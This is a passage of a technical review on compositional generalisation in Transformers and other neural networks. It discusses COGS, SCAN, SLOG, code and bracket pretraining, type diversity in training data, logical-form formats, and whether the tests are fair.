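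Mueller and Linzen also found that accuracy rose much more when extra weights went into additional layers than when they went into wider ones. Depth is a feature of the architecture, but it isn't specific to grammar. One explanation they consider is that each layer can combine phrases found by the previous layer into larger ones.

### Does program code help?

Pretraining on code might explain part of newer models' lead over T5 on CFQ, because code, like logical forms, has nested brackets and functions that take arguments. Orhan's comparison of code and English pretraining did not isolate the effect of code.

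In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) pretrained 374-million-parameter models on different mixtures of English web text and code, using five random seeds for each mixture. In one series, they replaced text with code while keeping the total at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept all the text and added code, and they trained comparison models with an equal amount of extra text instead of the code.

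Code helped most on the structural types of COGS with the shorter logical forms. As the share of code goes from zero to 100%, the fitted lines rise by 14.7 points in the first series and 16.5 in the second, but the mixtures tested contained at most 90% and 50% code, respectively. Within those ranges, the lines rise by about 13 and 8 points. In the second series, the models trained with code also beat those trained with additional text, so the benefit did not come simply from more data.

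With the original logical forms, accuracy on the structural types stayed near zero for every mixture. This fits the earlier experiments, where pretraining helped with structure mainly when the output format was convenient.

Petty and colleagues tested whether code helps only by teaching models to close their brackets. The share of outputs with balanced brackets hardly changed, so the models must have become better at putting the right words in the right roles. On a test where the model had to turn active English sentences into passive ones, however, more code lowered accuracy, even when the amount of English stayed the same. Code therefore doesn't teach a general ability to combine familiar parts, or at least not one that these models could use when writing English.

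### Pretraining on brackets before English

Models can also learn structure from data that contain no natural language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) tested "pre-pretraining", a short stage of training on an artificial language before ordinary pretraining, and compared four such languages.

| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | One kind of bracket, always balanced |
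| *k*-Dyck | `([{}])` | Several kinds, properly nested |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | `([{])}` | Several kinds, each balanced, but pairs may cross |
| Copy language | `123123` | Any string followed by itself |

They expected a language to help if it has nested structure and a Transformer can learn its rule in a way that extends to longer strings. They judged the second condition using C-RASP, the small programming language that Veitsman and colleagues used to predict which copying tasks Transformers can learn. Only 1-Dyck and *k*-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions.

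*k*-Shuffle Dyck worked best. A model with a billion weights normally needed 1.63 billion tokens of English to reach a certain accuracy at predicting the next token. With this pre-pretraining it needed 1.10 billion in total, including about 30 million tokens of brackets, which is a saving of

$$1 - \frac{1.10}{1.63} \approx 33\%$$

The copy language did not improve prediction, and random strings made it worse. Strings that imitated the short-range statistics of *k*-Shuffle Dyck, but not its bracket rule, helped less than *k*-Shuffle Dyck itself, so the rule seems to matter. The evidence for the C-RASP condition is weaker, because *k*-Dyck has no C-RASP program but came second, ahead of 1-Dyck, which has one. Vocabulary size may have affected this comparison, since 1-Dyck uses only two symbols and the others use 128.

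All four languages also improved the models' ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences on a test called BLiMP, although accuracy fell on some parts of it. The same amount of extra English did not improve the overall score. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the models could translate new combinations into logical forms. Also, 1.6 billion tokens is far less than the trillion T5 trained on, and the saving might shrink or disappear at that scale.

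Two studies from 2026 found less benefit. Yang and colleagues pretrained small models on the bracket language *k*-Shuffle Dyck and then on 10 million words. They compared these models with an ordinary Transformer and one whose training pushes its attention to follow each sentence's syntax tree. The tree-based model did best on three broad grammar tests, including BLiMP. Neither method helped consistently on the four phenomena that linguists often cite as too rare in children's input to be learned without innate knowledge. The tree-based model did better on forming questions and on words like "herself". Bracket training helped with restrictions on where a question word can come from, but only when combined with a temporary preference for recent words.

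With the same English text for both, explicit structure did better in this comparison than a weaker structural bias from data. But the comparison may somewhat understate the benefit of training on brackets. Yang and colleagues trained on them for 2,000 steps, whereas Hu and colleagues had found 500 steps best and more steps harmful, although a step may not involve the same amount of data in the two studies. The tree-based model also trained on separate sentences, while the others trained on longer chunks of text.

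In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of data. They trained GPT-2-style models first on artificial grammars, piano music, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to a local rule), and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The grammars, the music and the simpler cellular automata clearly improved next-token prediction. After training on the best of these, a model needed only about 60% as many tokens to match one trained on language alone.

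Better prediction did not reliably lead to better scores on language tests. The most helpful non-language data, from the simpler cellular automata, raised average scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Even on tests of syntax alone, no kind of data raised scores by more than two points. Training first on English Wikipedia raised the averages by 1.2 to 1.3 points and improved prediction far more than any alternative. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that structural data can partly replace language for learning to predict the next token, but does not reliably support broader generalisation.

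Their results also weaken the case that structure explains every gain in prediction. Even training on random numbers improved prediction slightly, whereas Hu and colleagues found that random strings made it worse. One possible reason for the difference is that Veitsman and colleagues gave their models new embeddings before the language stage. Artificial training can evidently improve prediction by giving the weights a better starting point, without teaching the model anything useful about structure.

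### Whose knowledge is it?

An augmented T5 is an ordinary Transformer that uses no grammar when it translates a sentence, so in that sense training data can replace a specialised architecture on SCAN and COGS. But the data came from a grammar, and CSL, like structure-aware parsers, has a built-in assumption that a sentence and its meaning divide into matching parts. Qiu and colleagues describe the method as transferring CSL's compositional bias to T5. Their result is therefore poor evidence that general pretraining makes such an assumption unnecessary.

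STEP is less task-specific, but it also depends on linguistic knowledge, because people chose its 14 operations and a parser supplied the trees. Code and speech to children are closer to ordinary pretraining data, since nobody produced them to teach a model how to generalise, but the evidence that they help is more limited. Code added about 8 to 13 points on structural types when the format was easy, and the benefits of simple language varied between studies.

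Whether a model learns structure from data or has it built in still matters in practice. T5 applied what it learned from CSL's examples to questions outside CSL's grammar, which a parser restricted to that grammar cannot do. But training on structural data does not guarantee good generalisation. STEP made T5 much worse at one kind of relative clause, and T5 still performed far worse than the AM parser on deep centre embedding.

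STEP also suits a controlled comparison better than CSL. It leaves the task's own examples unchanged, so researchers can compare it fairly with both T5 and a parser. CSL adds 100,000 task examples, and in the main comparison only a pretrained T5 received them. Training an unpretrained Transformer on the same examples would show how much of the 99.5% score on COGS depends on pretraining.

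## More varied training data with the same Transformer

The grammar-generated examples that took T5 to 99.5% on COGS included structures that were meant to be held out for testing. In a September 2026 study, Moisio and colleagues kept the tested structure out of the training set and added other structures instead. A small Transformer with no pretraining then improved from 2% to 92% on sentences like "The cake on the table burned", the COGS type on which T5 and BART scored zero. Kim and Linzen had concluded that higher scores on COGS would require a stronger structural bias than a Transformer has. The new results suggest that much of the difficulty comes from a training set with hundreds of words but very few structures.

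### Counting structures instead of words

A grammar is a set of rules, each of which builds one kind of phrase. One rule builds noun phrases such as "a cat" and "the mice", and another adds a prepositional phrase to build "a cat on a mat" and "mice in the attic". Moisio and colleagues call the number of different rules that build a kind of phrase its *type diversity*. If the training set already has phrases built by these two rules, adding "a dog on a mat" leaves the type diversity of noun phrases unchanged, but adding "a dog that barked" raises it because that phrase needs a new rule. A single word also counts as a rule, so the measure applies to verbs as well as noun phrases.

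COGS varies its vocabulary much more than its noun-phrase structure. It has about 400 nouns, and even its smallest class of words, verbs like "say" that take a clause, has 20 members. But only three rules build its noun phrases: one for common nouns, one for names and one for nouns with a prepositional phrase, which appear only in objects in the training data.

Patel and colleagues had made a Transformer nearly perfect on SCAN's "jump" test by adding more verbs to the training data. Moisio and colleagues expected more kinds of noun phrase to help with "the cake on the table" in the same way. They regenerated COGS with Grammatical Framework, a programming language for writing grammars, added one feature at a time, and trained 12 models on each version.

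| Training set (each row includes the rows above) | Example of the addition | Accuracy on phrases moved from object to subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original structures | "a cat on a mat", in objects only | 1.7 |
| Participles in subjects | "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2 |
| Participles in objects too | "a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8 |
| Adjectives | "a small mouse" | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | "a mouse that walked" | 55.4 |
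| Plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3 |
| More verb tenses | "will walk" | 73.3 |
| Two artificial structures | "the dog a2 a deck" | 92.4 |

The amount of data does not explain the improvement. The first row already includes 60% more sentences of the old kinds, to match the size of the largest training set, and without them the score was 2.1%. Adding verb tenses is a useful control because it increases variety without introducing new noun phrases. It raised accuracy by four points, well within the variation between runs.

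The last step is less convincing because the model may treat the invented structures as near-copies of the one under test. In "the dog a2 a deck", the invented word "a2" stands between two nouns just as "on" would, and the logical form differs from that of a prepositional phrase only in its label. With the natural additions alone, the model reaches about 73%.

That is close to the 71.5% that the AM parser with BERT achieved on this type after training on standard COGS, and the 92.4% is close to LeAR's 92.5%. The comparison is rough because the output formats and scoring differ. But the parsers reached their scores without the extra structures, so built-in rules seem to make up for a lack of variety in the training data on this type.

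### Words and structures compared in SCAN

Moisio and colleagues made 120 versions of SCAN to compare lexical and structural generalisation more directly. They held out one verb ("jump"), one pattern for verb phrases ("opposite") and one invented command that reorders three verb phrases. Each of these appeared in the training set only in a single simple command, such as "walk opposite right". They then added as many as 90 invented verbs, 90 invented verb-phrase patterns and 16 reordering commands. In one of the new patterns, "walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.

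Accuracy on all three tests rose from between 0% and 3% when the training data had little diversity of the relevant kind to between 60% and 90% when it had much more. The increase was much the same for the verb as for the two structures, so Moisio and colleagues conclude that structural generalisation is not inherently harder for Transformers.

However, each structure in these tests is marked by its own word. Learning "opposite" from one example is much like learning a new word that rearranges its neighbours. In COGS, the model also has to connect a verb to its subject across an intervening phrase. The SCAN results therefore show that structures can be as easy to learn as words, but not that they usually are.

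Variety can also lower accuracy when the size of the training set is fixed, because more patterns leave fewer examples of each. Increasing the number of new verb-phrase patterns from zero to 90 lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76% with 90 added verbs, but raised it from 3% to 14% with only 10.

These experiments also conflict with the use of compound divergence as a measure of difficulty. Keysers and colleagues had found that accuracy fell as compound divergence, the difference between the combinations in the training and test sets, increased. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence. The average correlations were between 0.89 and 0.94 for "jump" and the reordering command, and 0.96 for "opposite". The test set stayed the same while the training set gained combinations that the test set lacked, which increased divergence but also gave the model more evidence about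 how the language works.

Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of how difficult a test is. Their results do not overturn the findings on CFQ, because Keysers and colleagues held the divergence of individual parts almost constant, whereas adding new verbs and patterns increases that divergence. But two datasets with the same compound divergence can differ greatly in difficulty.

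### What the logical forms contribute

Wu and colleagues explained the scores of zero on COGS differently. In the training set, prepositional phrases appear only in objects, which come late in the sentence. The term for such a phrase therefore never comes first in the logical form and never contains the low variable numbers that belong to subjects. The logical form of "The cake on the table burned" requires both. In the errors they examined from ordinary models, the prepositional term never came first. Zheng and Lapata had noticed the same problem with the order of terms.

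To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues changed some of the training sentences without putting a prepositional phrase in any subject. They moved some objects to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", and inserted "um" at random to shift the numbering. In a separate experiment, they added participial phrases to both subjects and objects, as in "a leaf painting the spaceship". None of the models were pretrained.

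| Accuracy on phrases moved from object to subject (%) | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some objects moved to the front | 8.1 | 18.6 |
| The same, with "um" inserted | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Participles added | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| Participles added, with the symbol for prepositions | 88.7 | 82.7 |
| ReCOGS, the revised benchmark | 13.4 | 4.5 |

Order and numbering evidently account for part of the failure, since changing only these raised the Transformer's score from zero to about 20%. The 82.7% is much weaker evidence because, as Moisio and colleagues point out, giving participles the same symbol as prepositions makes "painting" another preposition, so the model has in effect seen a prepositional phrase in a subject.

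They also doubted that order and numbering explained the 24.7%. If order and numbering were the cause, participles in subjects alone should help just as much, because the new order and the low numbers occur in subjects. Moisio and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 32.0% with participles in both positions, but only 0.2% with participles in subjects alone. The model apparently has to see the same kinds of phrase in both positions before it treats subjects and objects as interchangeable. The 32.0% varied widely between runs, but order alone can't easily explain the contrast with 0.2%.

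Small details of the format affect the other COGS types too. Every variable in the original logical forms starts with the meaningless prefix "x _". Removing it raised the Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% on sentences whose object is a name that appears only on its own in training. For the nesting types, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones, which added the high variable numbers missing from the training data without adding deeper nesting. Their small models then did far better than earlier Transformers on both types. This suggests that length and variable numbering caused most of the earlier failures, although the SLOG results on centre embedding show that they cannot explain every failure on nesting.

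ReCOGS combines several of these changes. It drops the redundant symbols and includes the longer examples, the moved objects and the "um" insertions. It also replaces word positions with random variable numbers, and its scoring accepts any order of terms and any consistent numbering. The Transformer's 4.5% is above zero but below the 20.5% in the table. Random numbering seems to be the main reason for the lower score, because scores rose considerably when Wu and colleagues restored the original numbers. The COGS format therefore makes the task harder in some ways, but it also gives the model a clue about each word's position in the sentence.

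A reviewer worried that researchers might keep reformatting the data just to raise scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the risk, but argue that changing the format doesn't compromise the test if the old and new logical forms mean exactly the same thing.

Moisio and colleagues varied both format and diversity on 13 of SLOG's 17 types. They left out three types with deeper nesting, which require unseen variable names, and one that Transformers already handle well. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of the more varied noun phrases. The gains were very uneven. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% on centre embedding at three levels and about 35% on prepositional phrases in subjects, but reached only 1.8% on relative clauses in subjects.

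The order of terms in a logical form can cause errors that look like a failure to learn structure. For "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the correct logical form has a question mark as the recipient. Models trained with the terms in sentence order often put a question mark in the slot for the thing returned as well, and 63.2% of their outputs had more than one. In that order, the slot comes before the jacket, and in the training questions a slot whose filler had not yet appeared always took the question mark. When the jacket came first, 18.1% of outputs had this error. But the same reordering lowered accuracy on relative clauses in subjects to zero, so no single order was best for every type.

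### Is the test fair?

A model can fail a test because of its own limits or because the training data never settled the right answer. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They imagine a simple learner that knows the tree for every example and keeps a table for each rule, listing every input the rule has received and the result. If this learner could master the whole task from the training set, the training set is fair. A sufficient condition is that for every position *a* in the tree, and every input *i* that the rule there can receive,

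$$\text{some training example gives input } i \text{ to the rule at } a$$

A fair test can still contain sentences that weren't in the training data. For logical statements such as "if true, then not false", the training data must include all four pairs of truth values as inputs to "if" and both values as inputs to "not". It doesn't matter which expression produced a value, so four of the eight statements in Geiger and colleagues' example are enough to determine the answers to the other four.

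Whether the object-to-subject test in COGS fails this condition depends on what counts as the input to the rule that joins a subject to a verb. If the input is the phrase's full logical form, as Moisio and colleagues assume, "the cake on the table" is a new input. If the input is an entity, as in LeAR, the rule has received entities throughout training, and "on the table" only adds a fact about one of them. Parsers like LeAR have the assumption that the input is an entity built in, whereas a Transformer has to learn it, and COGS gives it little evidence to learn from.

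According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts made a stronger claim in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks* (2025), arguing that the object-to-subject test is not well posed and differs fundamentally from a lexical test. As evidence, they made a lexical test harder by removing the similarities between the test word and other words of its class, and made the object-to-subject test easier by adding some of the test sentences to training. They also found that pretrained language models had no trouble with the object-to-subject test. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show that the test is harder than some lexical ones, not that it lacks a right answer.

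Wu and colleagues take an intermediate position. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that has met a kind of phrase only in objects could reasonably conclude that it belongs only there. Wu and colleagues still think it is worth testing whether a model can reach the intended generalisation.

Moisio and colleagues accept that the condition is sufficient for fairness but not that it is necessary, and point to people's ability to understand unfamiliar subjects. But people who can do this have already encountered a great many kinds of subject. By Moisio and colleagues' own account of type diversity, people's ability is therefore little evidence of what to expect from a learner that has encountered only COGS's three kinds of noun phrase.

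A fair training set also doesn't guarantee success. Geiger and colleagues built such a set for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences with words like "every", "some" and "no". They trained each model on 500,000 pairs and also taught it how the matching phrases within each pair were related. Four standard models, including an LSTM with attention, got between 47% and 54% right. Two networks that combined both sentences in a single tree got 80% and 90%.

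Geiger and colleagues attributed the failures to the architecture, since doubling the size of the networks' vectors made almost no difference. A network that built a separate tree for each sentence got only 54%, so trees alone were not enough. The successful networks had the task's own structure built in. The experiment predates the wide use of Transformers in such tests and involved no pretraining, so it mainly shows that fairness and built-in structure are separate issues.

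### Why some pretrained models pass

Jabbar and colleagues succeeded with pretrained models, which seems to contradict the zeros that T5 and BART scored on the same type. They attribute their success to pretraining data that already contained subjects like "the cake on the table". But the pretraining data for T5 and BART must also have contained many such subjects, so exposure cannot be the only difference.

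The output format is a likely explanation. On SLOG's version of this type, T5-base scored 0.8% with the full logical forms and 74.5% with the short ones, though these results come from two studies that differed in how they chose settings and scored answers. The short forms keep everything about the cake inside one pair of brackets, which is closer to how the English phrase works.

The model also matters, since LLaMA-7B did much better than T5 with the full forms. The training set may matter too, because SLOG includes standalone phrases like "the cat on the table" in training and COGS doesn't. Moisio and colleagues do not say which models, format or training method Jabbar and colleagues used, so we can't tell from their account which of these differences was decisive. Fine-tuning the same models on the original COGS examples in both formats, with the same scoring, would separate the effect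 of format from that of the model.

### When ordinary networks do combine familiar parts

Two studies outside language give more precise conditions for success. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks and have no mechanism for handling structure. Each task combines *K* modules chosen from a set of *M*. A module is a grid of numbers, Θ, and the network has to learn to compute

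$$f(x) = \Omega\, \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k} z_k \Theta_k x\Big)$$

Here *z* gives the weight of each chosen module, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω converts the result into an output. The number of possible tasks grows roughly as *M* to the power of *K*, so there are soon too many for a network to memorise.

With 16 modules combined three at a time, the networks predicted the outputs of unseen combinations almost perfectly, with R² between 0.95 and 1.00. This held whether the input described the task with numbers, with a sentence such as "Use module A and module B", or only with examples. Larger networks did better when they had enough training tasks, even though they also had more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks to within an error ε using on the order of

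$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M$$

neurons. The number of neurons needed therefore grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Success also depended on which combinations were in the training set. Every module had to appear, and no group of modules could appear only with each other. COGS seems to meet both conditions, since subjects, verbs and prepositional phrases all occur together in its training sentences. So the conditions can't be sufficient for language. One likely reason is that a sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts, while "the cake on the table" can have different roles in a sentence.

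In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, a November 2026 study centred on position, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained small Transformers to apply a sequence of functions, such as sorting or keeping only the vowels, to a string of letters. Some models wrote only the final answer, and others the result of every step.

Many apparently new sequences of functions do the same thing as a familiar one. For example, the most frequent letter in a string is the same whether or not one sorts the string first. Pruthi and colleagues call this *composition equivalence*. Models that wrote only the final answer got 70% right when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training set, but 4% when none did. In another version of the task, the functions were random letter substitutions, so no two sequences were equivalent. The answer-only models scored zero on every sequence length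 from two to six, while models that wrote out each step remained almost perfect.

The second factor they identify, *module coverage*, is how well training represents each function in each position. They measure the gap as

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_j)\big)$$

where *T* with subscript *j* is the function in position *j* of a sequence of length *k*. D_KL is zero when a function is equally common in that position in both sets, and grows as the two sets diverge. Accuracy fell steadily as this gap widened, even for models that wrote out every step.

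Both factors may matter for larger models. The effect of equivalence also appeared in a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights. Llama 3-8B became much better at predicting a program's output when its fine-tuning data contained other programs with the same function, but only slightly better when it did not. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that those programs also differed in other ways, and that their controlled results cover only sequences, not nested structures.

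By analogy, the object-to-subject test in COGS has an extreme coverage gap, because a structure that is common in objects is absent from subjects in the training data. With the diversified COGS data, accuracy rose as other kinds of noun phrase appeared in both positions, even though natural prepositional phrases never appeared in the training subjects. It may be enough for training to show that two positions accept the same category of phrase.

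### Could pretraining help by supplying variety?

Ordinary English has far more kinds of noun phrase than even the diversified COGS. Moisio and colleagues' examples include "the cat's owner", "a fire engine" and "my friend Bob". They think the gap between lexical and structural generalisation is probably insignificant in Transformers trained on real data. If so, pretraining might help mainly by supplying the variety that small benchmarks lack.

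Research in other areas makes this plausible. In experiments on images, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that the diversity of the data, not simply the amount, drove compositional generalisation. Moisio and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Raventós and colleagues, which found that in-context learning generalised to new problems only when pretraining included enough different tasks.

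T5's zeros on COGS are the main difficulty for this idea, because T5's pretraining text was extremely varied. Pretraining may teach a model which English phrases are interchangeable, but not that their logical forms are. That would explain why T5 does so much better with the short forms, which keep each phrase's meaning together. In the diversified COGS, by contrast, every new noun phrase came with its logical form.

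Mueller and Linzen's models learned more about forming questions from speech to children than from Wikipedia, although speech to children presumably contains fewer kinds of structure. This result also fits poorly with the simple idea that more varied data leads to better generalisation. Variety may help only if it is of a particular kind, or is simple enough for a small model to learn.

The closest direct evidence is Misra and Mahowald's finding that models can learn phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related ones. Moisio and colleagues consider this an example of type diversity in principle, but suspect that the phrases' close resemblance mattered more.

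A proper test would vary the number of structures in the pretraining text while keeping its length and vocabulary the same. Researchers could remove relative clauses from one version, participles from another and both from a third. From all versions, they would also have to delete every subject that contains a prepositional phrase, so that no model had already seen the tested structure. They would then fine-tune each model on both the original and the diversified COGS.

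If variety is what matters, removing kinds of noun phrase from the pretraining text should lower accuracy on the original COGS. Pretraining should also help much less when the task's own examples are already varied. If it helps just as much with varied examples, it must be contributing something other than variety. Testing a structure-aware parser on both the original and the more varied training sets would show whether built-in rules still have an advantage once the data are varied. Moisio and colleagues tested neither pretrained models nor parsers on their diversified datasets.
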